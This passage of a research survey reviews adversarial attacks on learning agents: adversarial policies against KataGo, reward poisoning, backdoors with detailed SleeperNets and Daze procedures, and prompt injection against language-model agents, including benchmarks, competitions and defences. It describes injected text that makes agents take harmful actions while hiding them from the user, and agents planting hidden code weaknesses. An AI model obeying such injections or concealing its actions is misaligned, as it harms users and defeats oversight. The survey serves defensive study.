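All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring. The exception, in the first row, led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier boards stopped it from recapturing. People find the different rings similar and equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle each version it trained on but did not reliably recognise the next.

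The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But the nine rounds also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the version from before the defence beat the defended one in 66 per cent of games. Finding new attacks used 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

The original ring adversary took far less computing than KataGo, but it still needed about 2,223 days, or six years, on one V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning at the time. Wang and colleagues put this at 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10 per cent because they used a higher estimate for KataGo. The figure for the vision transformer is 467 per cent, mainly because that program trained for only 563 processor-days. Adapting the existing adversary to it added about 400 processor-days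 to the original 2,223.

Since the new type of network failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against opponents with its own blind spots will rarely face attacks on them. The researchers did not train a strong Go program another way to test this, but they suggest training against a varied population of opponents.

When Tseng and colleagues revised their paper in January 2025, none of the Go programs they had tested had withstood newly trained adversaries. They cite another group's design, part convolutional and part transformer, as more robust but still vulnerable. It is unclear whether any Go program has withstood such attacks since.

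### Related attacks in other games, 2025 and 2026

Later research has extended the idea beyond zero-sum games. In a cooperative game, an adversary can lower the victim's score by refusing to do its share, which reveals no mistake by the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an adversary that brought every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins. A version of the attack that rules out self-sabotage still exposed weaknesses in the victims. Gleave and colleagues had kept to competitive games for a similar reason, since even the best possible policy can do badly with an uncooperative partner.

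Other work looks for failures without training an opponent at length. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for game situations where a policy plays badly. It needs no gradients or training and is much faster than the attack on KataGo. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies models that generate moves in a board game, again restricting the attacker to legal moves. One version of the attack picks the move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one.

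### Evasion or a gap in training

One could object that none of this is evasion, because the adversary takes the victim into situations missing from its training rather than disguising anything. On this view, any learned system might fail in such situations, and the remedy is to add them to the training. There is evidence for this view. Rings are rare in normal Go, the robots' networks reacted to the adversaries as to something unfamiliar, and training on a particular attack quickly stopped that attack.

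Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the results. Gleave and colleagues also had the victims play against robots that moved at random or not at all, which were just as unlike normal opponents. These robots won less than 1 per cent of games in sumo and against the runner. Wang and colleagues ran similar tests in Go with simple programs that placed stones at random, along the edges or in mirror image of KataGo's moves. The programs hardly ever beat the version of KataGo that could not pass early. But random and motionless robots won 30 to 50 per cent of penalty shoot-outs, and the edge strategy won 45 per cent of its games as white against unpatched KataGo without search. Unfamiliarity may explain most of the losses in those cases. In the others, the adversary had to search for the particular unfamiliar behaviour that would beat the victim, as attackers of image classifiers do.

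A common reply to the objection is that KataGo is too strong for poor training to explain its defeats. Its strength does rule out general incompetence, which the robot experiments could not, but it does not show that KataGo's training was complete. A program's rating comes from games against people and other programs, and these opponents almost never build rings, so the rating does not measure how well the program handles them, just as a spam filter's ordinary test accuracy does not measure how well it handles disguised email.

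The objection also draws too sharp a distinction, because evasion attacks on classifiers, too, work by finding inputs that the model didn't learn to handle well. The attack on KataGo is an evasion attack because someone deliberately produces such inputs against a finished system. The robot that trips the runner is a different case, because it wins at least partly by force.

Unlike a policy under an observation attack, which can fail while reasoning correctly from false observations, KataGo receives the true board position, so more accurate input could not have helped it. It is still unclear whether covering more attacks would be enough. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but nine rounds did not cover all the variations on a single attack.

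## Mapping the classifier threat model onto agents, 2018 to 2026

The attacks on agents described so far alter an observation or control an opponent. An attacker can also tamper with an agent's rewards, its motor commands, or the simulator in which it learns. Since 2018, when Behzadan and Munir applied the terms "evasion" and "poisoning" to agents, researchers have tried in several surveys to fit all these attacks into the existing security threat model for classifiers.

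Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that attacks on agents are "strongly inspired" by much older attacks on classifiers. The paper is a revised version of the survey that gave the example of a car with imprecise sensors. It cites work as recent as 2025, and Biggio and Roli are among its co-authors. It covers 86 studies according to its abstract, and "more than 50 papers" on attacks and defences according to its introduction.

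### The two threat models side by side

The table compares Biggio and Roli's framework for classifiers with its counterpart for agents. The last row also draws on the attacks in earlier sections.

| | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at test time | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | The lowest possible return, or a chosen state |
| Goal at training time | Many errors, or errors on chosen inputs | Failure to learn the task, a policy the attacker has chosen, or a chosen action in certain situations |
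| Knowledge of the system | Training data, features, learning algorithm, trained parameters | The same, plus the reward function and how the environment responds to actions |
| Knowledge during the attack | The input, and perhaps the classifier's answers to queries | The observation, action and reward at each step, which may arrive too late |
| What the attacker can change | Training data or test inputs | Observations, actions, rewards or the environment |
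| Limit on the change | A budget for each input | A budget for each observation, a number of steps, or what another agent can physically do |

Demontis and colleagues keep the three security violations of the older taxonomy: integrity, availability and privacy. They count both test-time goals, lowering the agent's return and steering it to a chosen outcome such as driving a car into a dead end, as integrity violations. The first goal loosely corresponds to making a classifier output any wrong label, and the second to making it output a specific wrong label. But one wrong action may achieve neither goal, so the attacker's objective has to cover a whole episode.

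The old categories do not fit agents neatly. An availability violation originally meant so many errors that people could no longer rely on a system, a definition that also fits a car that keeps leaving the road. The survey applies the categories inconsistently. It lists the adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues as an integrity violation, but later gives adversarial policies as an example of an availability violation.

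Some attackers want to benefit themselves rather than make the system fail. In an attack by Qu and colleagues, which the survey describes, a group of drivers deceives a reinforcement learning system that controls traffic. Their vehicles report duplicates of themselves, so the system responds to traffic that does not exist and the group's total travel time falls. Like spammers, these drivers want a particular service from the system, and any harm to others is a side effect. A designer who tests only for attacks that minimize the system's return could miss this one.

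### Knowledge that arrives too late

The division into white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks carries over to agents, but there is more for the attacker to know. For example, an attacker may need a copy of the environment to practise in. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, criticise the earlier BadRL attack for needing this. BadRL trains its own Q-network on the victim's task to find the states where a wrong action does the most harm. This training is unlikely to be possible if the victim's environment is proprietary.

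Timing also matters more for agents, because an observation is soon out of date, whereas a spammer can spend a week on one email. If a car's camera takes 30 images a second, an attacker has about 33 milliseconds to receive each image, compute a change and deliver it. Some of the threat models that Demontis and colleagues review therefore assume delayed knowledge, meaning that the state changes before the attacker learns everything about it.

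One solution is to compute the change in advance. According to the survey, Tekgul and colleagues argued that a practical attack should not depend on the current state, because there are too many states to prepare for each one. They used a "universal" change, a single pattern that works on many observations. Kos and Song had already shown that one change could be reused for ten frames of Pong. The other solution is to predict what comes next, as Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack did with a video prediction network.

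The sequence of observations can also help the defender, because each observation should follow from the ones before it. In a second 2017 paper, Lin and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. Their detector compares the policy's action on the predicted frame with its action on the frame it receives, and a large difference suggests an attack. This check wouldn't work for a spam filter that receives unrelated emails. The detector also takes time to run, and a car may have to act before it finishes.

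### Attacks on actions and rewards

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for an attacker: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Altering an observation is the most similar to evading a classifier. Altering a reward during training resembles changing a training label, although a reward is only a score for the action the agent took and does not identify the correct action.

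In an action attack, the policy receives a true observation and chooses as usual, but the attacker changes the command before the motors carry it out. The equivalent attack on a spam filter would change its verdict from "spam" to "legitimate" after it had decided. At test time, an action attack exploits no weakness in the policy's perception, but it can show how well the policy recovers from mistakes it did not make.

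During training, the same interference poisons what the agent learns, even though the attacker changes no image or reward. Suppose a robot chooses to step left, the attacker makes it step right, and it falls. The learning algorithm records a step to the left followed by a fall, so the robot learns to avoid stepping left.

An attacker may also just observe an agent without interfering. The survey found one privacy attack on reinforcement learning, in which Chen and colleagues copied an agent by observing its actions. They identified the family of algorithms used to train it, then trained a copy to imitate it. The copy performed well and behaved much like the original, even repeating its errors. An attacker could also use such a copy as a surrogate model for developing evasion attacks.

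### How strong was the inspiration?

Demontis and colleagues support their claim with a timeline that pairs attacks on agents with older attacks on classifiers.

| Type of attack | On classifiers | On agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 2004–2005 | 2017 |
| Poisoning that stops a system from working properly | 2012 | 2017 |
| Poisoning that affects chosen cases | 2017 | 2018 |
| Backdoor | 2017 | 2020 |
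| Model stealing | 2016 | 2021 |

Biggio and Roli's timeline traces evasion of agents back to Dalvi and colleagues and to Lowd and Meek, but the 2017 attacks took their methods from research on images. The dates alone don't show that the earlier work inspired the later attacks. Biggio and Roli helped to build the older field, so they have some interest in presenting later work as a continuation of it.

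The survey's general categories of attacker goals carried over to agents, but researchers had to replace the goal of causing a wrong label with that of causing a low return or a chosen state. For attacker knowledge, surrogates and the three levels of access carried over almost unchanged, but timing was new. The threat models differ most on attacker capability because a classifier, unlike an agent, has no actions that change its next input.

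Some attacks on classifiers have not been demonstrated against reinforcement learning agents. According to the survey, one of these is the sponge attack, which feeds a system inputs that make it respond slowly. The delay alone could be dangerous in a self-driving car.

### Poisoning the reward

The survey describes a method by Majadas and colleagues in which the attacker occasionally flips the sign of the reward when the environment reaches a chosen state. The attacker does not need to know what the agent has learned.

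Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for reaching the correct door and 0 for the wrong one. If the attacker flips a share p of the rewards at the correct door, the average reward there is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

At p = 0.3, the correct door still gives an average reward of 0.4, so the robot should eventually learn to prefer it. At p = 0.6, the average falls to −0.2, so the wrong door looks better. Majadas and colleagues found that agents that rarely tried random actions during training resisted the attack better.

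Other reward attacks make the agent learn a particular policy, such as going to a location the attacker has chosen. With either kind of attack, the finished agent behaves badly all the time, so its designer is likely to notice before releasing it.

### Paying an agent to obey a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training so that the agent behaves normally until it observes a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign, and then takes an action the attacker chose. The attack resembles evasion because the attacker still has to alter an input at test time, but it exploits a weakness that the attacker created during training.

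TrojDRL, an early backdoor attack on agents that play Atari games, adds a trigger to some training observations and replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does not. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea showed that such fixed rewards can fail in two ways.

- The payment may be too small. Suppose the target action ends the game, while another action leads to a state worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, obeying is worth 1 and disobeying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger.
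- The payment may distort ordinary behaviour. If the trigger appears at one step in 20, a detour of ten extra steps earns an obedient agent about 0.5 in payments. The agent will take the detour if the delay costs less than that.

In this example, a larger reward from the attacker would solve the first problem but make the second worse. Rathbun and colleagues proved that in some environments no fixed reward achieves both of the attacker's aims.

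Their own attack, SleeperNets, adjusts the payment to what the agent expects to earn later. When the agent takes action a in a triggered state and moves to state s′, the poisoned reward is

r′ = [1 if a is the target action, otherwise 0] − γV(s′)

V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy. The learning algorithm adds γV(s′) to the reward when it evaluates an action, so the two terms cancel. In the example above, disobeying now gives a reward of −9 plus a future value of 9, for a total of 0, while obeying still gives 1. The agent therefore learns to obey whatever the consequences. A second correction, on the step that leads into a triggered state, removes any reason to seek or avoid the trigger.

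The attacker does not know V exactly, and has to estimate it as follows.

1. Let the agent finish an episode and record all its observations, actions and rewards.
2. Pick a small random share of the steps.
3. Use the rest of the recorded episode to estimate the values of the states around each chosen step.
4. Add the trigger to the chosen observations and replace their rewards.
5. Pass the altered record to the learning algorithm.

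Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets in six environments, including robot navigation, video games, simulated driving and stock trading. They report that it made agents obey the trigger significantly more often than earlier attacks, while preserving the return on the ordinary task. They poisoned fewer than one in 2,000 observations. At that rate, many of Kos and Song's Pong episodes, which lasted about 1,250 frames each, would contain no altered frame.

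They also proved that an agent that plays the poisoned game perfectly always obeys the trigger and otherwise performs the original task as well as possible. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the exact values. Real training meets these conditions only approximately, so the experiments are better evidence of how well the attack works in practice.

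### A simulator with a backdoor

SleeperNets requires the attacker to break into the computer that trains the agent. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues argued that altering a finished episode takes no more access than altering each step as it happens. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead describes attacks on finished episodes as more invasive, since they often require malware that can read and change the computer's memory.

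In the Daze attack, the attacker publishes a simulator and waits for others to train robots in it. Common robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, while the user's program computes the reward. The attacker therefore can't see or change the reward, and doesn't know what task the robot is learning. Daze instead relies on the fact that acting at random is a poor strategy for almost any task.

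1. At a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the agent's next action is the target action, or close enough to it, the simulator carries out an ordinary action instead and training continues as normal.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator carries out a random action and puts the agent in a "dazed" state, which it marks by altering the observation slightly.
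4. While the agent is dazed, the simulator ignores its choices and carries out random actions. After each one, the agent stays dazed with a fixed probability.

If that probability is 0.8, an agent that disobeys takes an average of six random actions, one at the trigger and five while dazed. The user's own reward function penalises the resulting bad play, so the agent learns to obey the trigger. In the ideal version of the attack, obeying doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the ordinary action in the second step is the one the agent would have chosen without the trigger. The simulator has no access to that choice, so the practical version has to do without it.

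Daze leaves the simulated physics unchanged, so checking whether objects fall and collide correctly would not reveal it. A user who can observe both the actions the agent chose and the actions the simulator carried out might detect it by comparing them.

Rathbun and colleagues report that Daze performed as well as or better than earlier backdoor attacks on simulated robots and Atari games, even though those attacks could read or change rewards. They also tried it on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. The TurtleBot crossed safely without the trigger but accelerated and crashed when the trigger appeared. They describe this as the first backdoor attack on reinforcement learning to transfer from a simulator to real robotic hardware.

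### Sensor data, printed patches and other cars

Most of the driving attacks that Demontis and colleagues review target end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into driving commands. The attackers usually want the car to leave its lane or crash. The attacks differ greatly in how much access they need.

An attacker who edits sensor data has the most control, because they can change each image differently. But they have to get inside the car's systems and work in real time.

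Someone who paints a pattern on the road or puts up a printed patch needs no access to the car. A patch is a small sticker with an obvious pattern, so the usual limit of a tiny change to each pixel does not apply. The attacker can compute the pattern beforehand, so they don't need to know each camera image in time to alter it. In an experiment described in the survey, Tanev and colleagues (2021) used a patch to stop a system trained to grasp objects by sight from doing its task. A roadside patch is harder to make work because the camera's view of it changes as the car approaches. Anyone who notices the patch can also remove it.

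Huang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that paint might mislead a car. Later, Boloor and colleagues tested painted patterns meant to make a car leave its lane, and Xiao and colleagues also tested painted patterns. In their survey, Demontis and colleagues count these among the few attacks on driving that consider what an attacker could physically do.

An attacker who drives another car can respond to the victim as it moves, and the victim's sensors detect the attacker's car correctly. But the attacker is limited to movements a car can make, and may be hurt in any crash they cause. A backdoor gives such a driver more influence. Wang and colleagues (2021) poisoned a system that controls traffic congestion so that particular positions and speeds of nearby cars would trigger the backdoor. The attacker needs access during training, but afterwards only has to drive in a way that produces the trigger.

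Most of the evidence on driving comes from simulators. The survey notes that the studies largely ignore sensor noise, delays, weather and lighting, and that few assume a realistic black-box attacker. A fall in return is also hard to interpret, because it might mean a slow journey or a collision. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend reporting collision rates and traffic violations too.

Defences have had even less testing. The survey found only two that researchers had evaluated for driving, one on a straight road and one at an intersection with several agents. Neither evaluation used a real vehicle. The survey suggests cost as one reason, since a suitable car easily costs more than $20,000. The safety standard ISO/PAS 8800, which extends vehicle safety engineering to AI, mostly covers accidental failures, such as those caused by insufficient training data, and does not include a comparable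 model of an attacker.

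## Language-model agents and untrusted input, 2023 to 2026

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, which are programs that read email, open web pages, edit files or pay bills. If an agent reads email, anyone who can email its user can add text to the model's input, so an attacker can try to mislead the agent without tampering with a camera or sensor.

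### An agent whose observations are text

A language-model agent works in the same loop as an agent that plays Pong. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's email. The state is everything in the user's inbox, calendar and files. The model starts with the request and a list of tools, and its first action is to call the tool that fetches messages. It reads the result, picks another action, and continues until it can answer. Some actions, such as deleting a message, change the state. What the model reads usually stays in its input, so a sentence in the first email can influence every later step. In Pong, by contrast, an altered image dropped out of the policy's input after four decisions.

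In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, since both arrive as text (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). A direct injection is in a user's message and overrides the developer's instructions. An indirect injection is in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the victim is usually the user. In a jailbreak, a related attack, users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

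Prompt injection is an evasion attack because it changes only the model's input. Indirect prompt injection resembles adversarial policies more than the altered screens in Pong, because the malicious email really is in the inbox and the agent reads it correctly, just as KataGo received the true board position.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The attacker usually wants the agent to take a particular action, such as forwarding a security code or transferring money, and many attackers also want to hide it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that users tend to look only at an agent's final answer, so an attack that leaves no trace there can go unnoticed.

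An attacker may have full access to the model's weights, see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or see only the text it writes. The attacker may also know the user's name, the available tools or the conversation so far. Debenedetti and colleagues tested how much it helps to know the names of the user and the model, using a stock injection against GPT-4o. The injection succeeded 45.8 per cent of the time when it included neither name, and 47.7 per cent when it included both correctly. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23 per cent, so an attacker who has to guess does better to leave the names out.

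An attacker can normally write in only one place open to outsiders, such as a product review or a comment in a file, but can usually write anything there.

### Gradients, surrogates and delayed harm

In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted gradient attacks to jailbreak language models. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker cannot change it by arbitrarily small amounts. Biggio and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with keyword counts in PDF files. Zou and colleagues used models with open weights as surrogates. They used these models' gradients to choose which tokens to try, and reported that the resulting text also worked on other models.

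The gradient method needs about 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens (500 steps of 512 queries each), according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Biggio said in his October 2025 keynote that the result is also easy to detect. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and recommend searching over whole texts instead. In one version, a second language model proposes a text, receives a score for how well it worked, and revises it. Repeated search with feedback has therefore carried over from image classifiers to language models better than the use of gradients has.

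Language-model agents also face a counterpart to attacks that plan ahead, because injected text can do harm long after the agent reads it. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an injection could tell an agent to wait until the user gives it a task with the tools the attacker needs. Dziemian and colleagues give an example of a coding agent that inserts a hidden weakness while fixing a bug, which causes damage only once someone exploits it. Tests rarely measure such delays. *AgentDojo* did not cover a series of requests in one conversation, and Dziemian and colleagues gave the agent a single turn.

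### No distance and no label

Research on images uses a perturbation budget to limit how much an attacker can change an image, but researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between texts. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing nearly every word. Researchers therefore limit where attackers can write and how many attempts they get. Nasr and colleagues did penalize length in a competition they ran, where a successful text earned 5,000 points minus one for each token. This resembles the penalties in early work on spam, but it was meant to encourage inventive attacks.

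The correct action for an agent is also often unclear, whereas a slightly altered image keeps its original label. One task in *AgentDojo* is to pay the bill in a certain file. The agent has to take the amount and account number from that file, so it cannot simply ignore the file's instructions. If the file also asked for a late fee to be paid to a second account, the right response would depend on whether the fee was genuine, and the agent might not be able to tell from the text alone.

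### A benchmark of office tasks

*AgentDojo* deals with this by fixing the goals of both sides in advance. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900. After each run, a program checks the state of the environment, for example whether an email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language-model judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

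The main test gave the attacker one stock text per case. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 92 per cent of the Slack cases, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. It never got the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker. More capable models were generally easier to attack. This may be partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it, so the low attack success rates against them are not evidence of good security.

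### Hundreds of thousands of attempts

Human attackers can try far more varied texts than a single template provides. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security firm Gray Swan held from March to April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Over 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts made an agent break its stated policy.

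That is about 3.4 per cent of attempts. The study's success rates are higher because they count user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1 per cent. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

The researchers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack caused violations in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks caused them in nearly all scenarios on most models. Attacks transferred between language models, as they do between image classifiers. Those that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses.

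Dziemian and colleagues, most of whom work for Gray Swan, AI developers or government institutes, report on a later competition. In it, 464 participants used indirect injection to attack 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

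Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That claim is too strong, because better attackers might have succeeded more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the competition between early 2026 and August.

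### Attacks designed for each defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attack success rates against most of these defences were near zero. As with the failed defences for image classifiers, the designers had mostly tested against fixed or generic attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

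To test the defences for agents, they used 80 cases from *AgentDojo* and allowed the search up to 800 queries per case. The table shows some of the results, with figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first three columns and for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in the last.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks solved | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
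| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks which text is trusted and which is not, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for prompt injections, stopped more attacks on Gemini than the other defences, but it also prevented the agent from doing almost half of its ordinary work. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. On Llama 3.3, an attacker who knew how MELON works succeeded in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for one who did not.

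The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a designer who relied on it would have judged the model safe. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no protection. They expect that a larger budget would close such gaps, but did not show it.

More than 500 people also attacked these defences, for $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. The best participant to try all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

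Training on known attacks did not help much either. Attackers had a reported success rate of 2 per cent on *AgentDojo* against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but the search reached 96 per cent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more injections made agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. Results on images favour adversarial training, which uses newly computed attacks rather than known ones.

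OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly describes an attacking model that learns through self-play. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the attacker earns rewards for making defending models fail, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting and finishing their tasks. In a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of new scenarios. After practising in simulation, it also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut one item's price to 50 cents, sell an expensive new item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order.

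### Rates that developers report

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what it counts and how many attempts the attacker gets. The table shows results for one model, Claude Opus 4.5. The first row comes from Dziemian and colleagues, and the next three come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the last two rows, Anthropic used its own adaptive attacker on an agent that browses the web.

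| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the public competition | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | 63.0% |
| Browser, up to 100 attempts per environment, model alone | 8.0% |
| The same, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have a 38 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 100. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The browser figures are the share of all attacks that worked, so they do not show how many environments were successfully attacked at least once.

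Newer models resist indirect injections better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model, uses a newer benchmark of these attacks. They succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Within 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5 per cent for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software.

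Anthropic itself ran this comparison of its models with its rivals', though it had built the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced the 2025 benchmark because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score on it. The benchmark tests how well models resist existing attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results give reason to expect that new attacks designed for Opus 5 would succeed more often.

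OpenAI measured a failure rate of only 0.05 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's direct injections, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic's much higher figure of 20.0 per cent is for indirect injections and allows 15 attempts. OpenAI had also trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, which may partly explain the low rate, since robots trained against one adversary were sometimes weaker against another.

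Other developers publish less about prompt injection than Anthropic does. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the spring of 2026 and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, and Google published no test of prompt injection for Gemini 3. The only figure for October 2026 is second-hand. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes that score to OpenAI. If it is correct, about one indirect injection in 35 succeeded.

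### Limiting what untrusted text can do

In his keynote, Biggio contrasted security research on machine learning from 2004 to 2024 with later work on language models. He said the earlier research studied "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation". He described attacks on language models as more realistic, but said security is "ill-defined" because alignment, meaning how a model ought to behave, has no clear definition. This makes defences harder to evaluate.

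The attacks are realistic. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an indirect injection extract data without any action by the user. Whether security is ill-defined depends on what a designer tries to secure. Nobody can list every correct response to every text, but a designer can name effects that untrusted text must never have, such as sending an email when the user only asked for a summary. The software around the model can then block those effects, even if the model follows the injected instructions. Biggio also doubted that securing models in isolation would be enough, and called for more research on whole systems.

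Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defence on GPT-4o. The model chooses which tools the task needs before it reads any untrusted data, and the program blocks all other tools. An agent summarising email, for example, gets a tool for reading messages but none for sending them. This reduced the attacker's success rate to 7.5 per cent. More elaborate systems, such as CaMeL from 2025, plan the agent's actions before it sees the data. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because most of the chosen attacks were guaranteed to fail against them, so their finding that adaptive attacks beat all twelve defences does not extend to this approach. Its guarantee resembles a certificate for an image classifier but needs no measure of distance, because it holds for any injected text.

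Restricting an agent's tools limits what it can do. The agent cannot plan ahead if it has to read one result to know what to do next, as when a user asks it to carry out the tasks listed in an email. In 17 per cent of the *AgentDojo* cases, the tools required for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Restricting tools also does nothing against text that only influences the agent's answer. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one listing contains an instruction to recommend that hotel, the agent can follow it without calling a forbidden tool.
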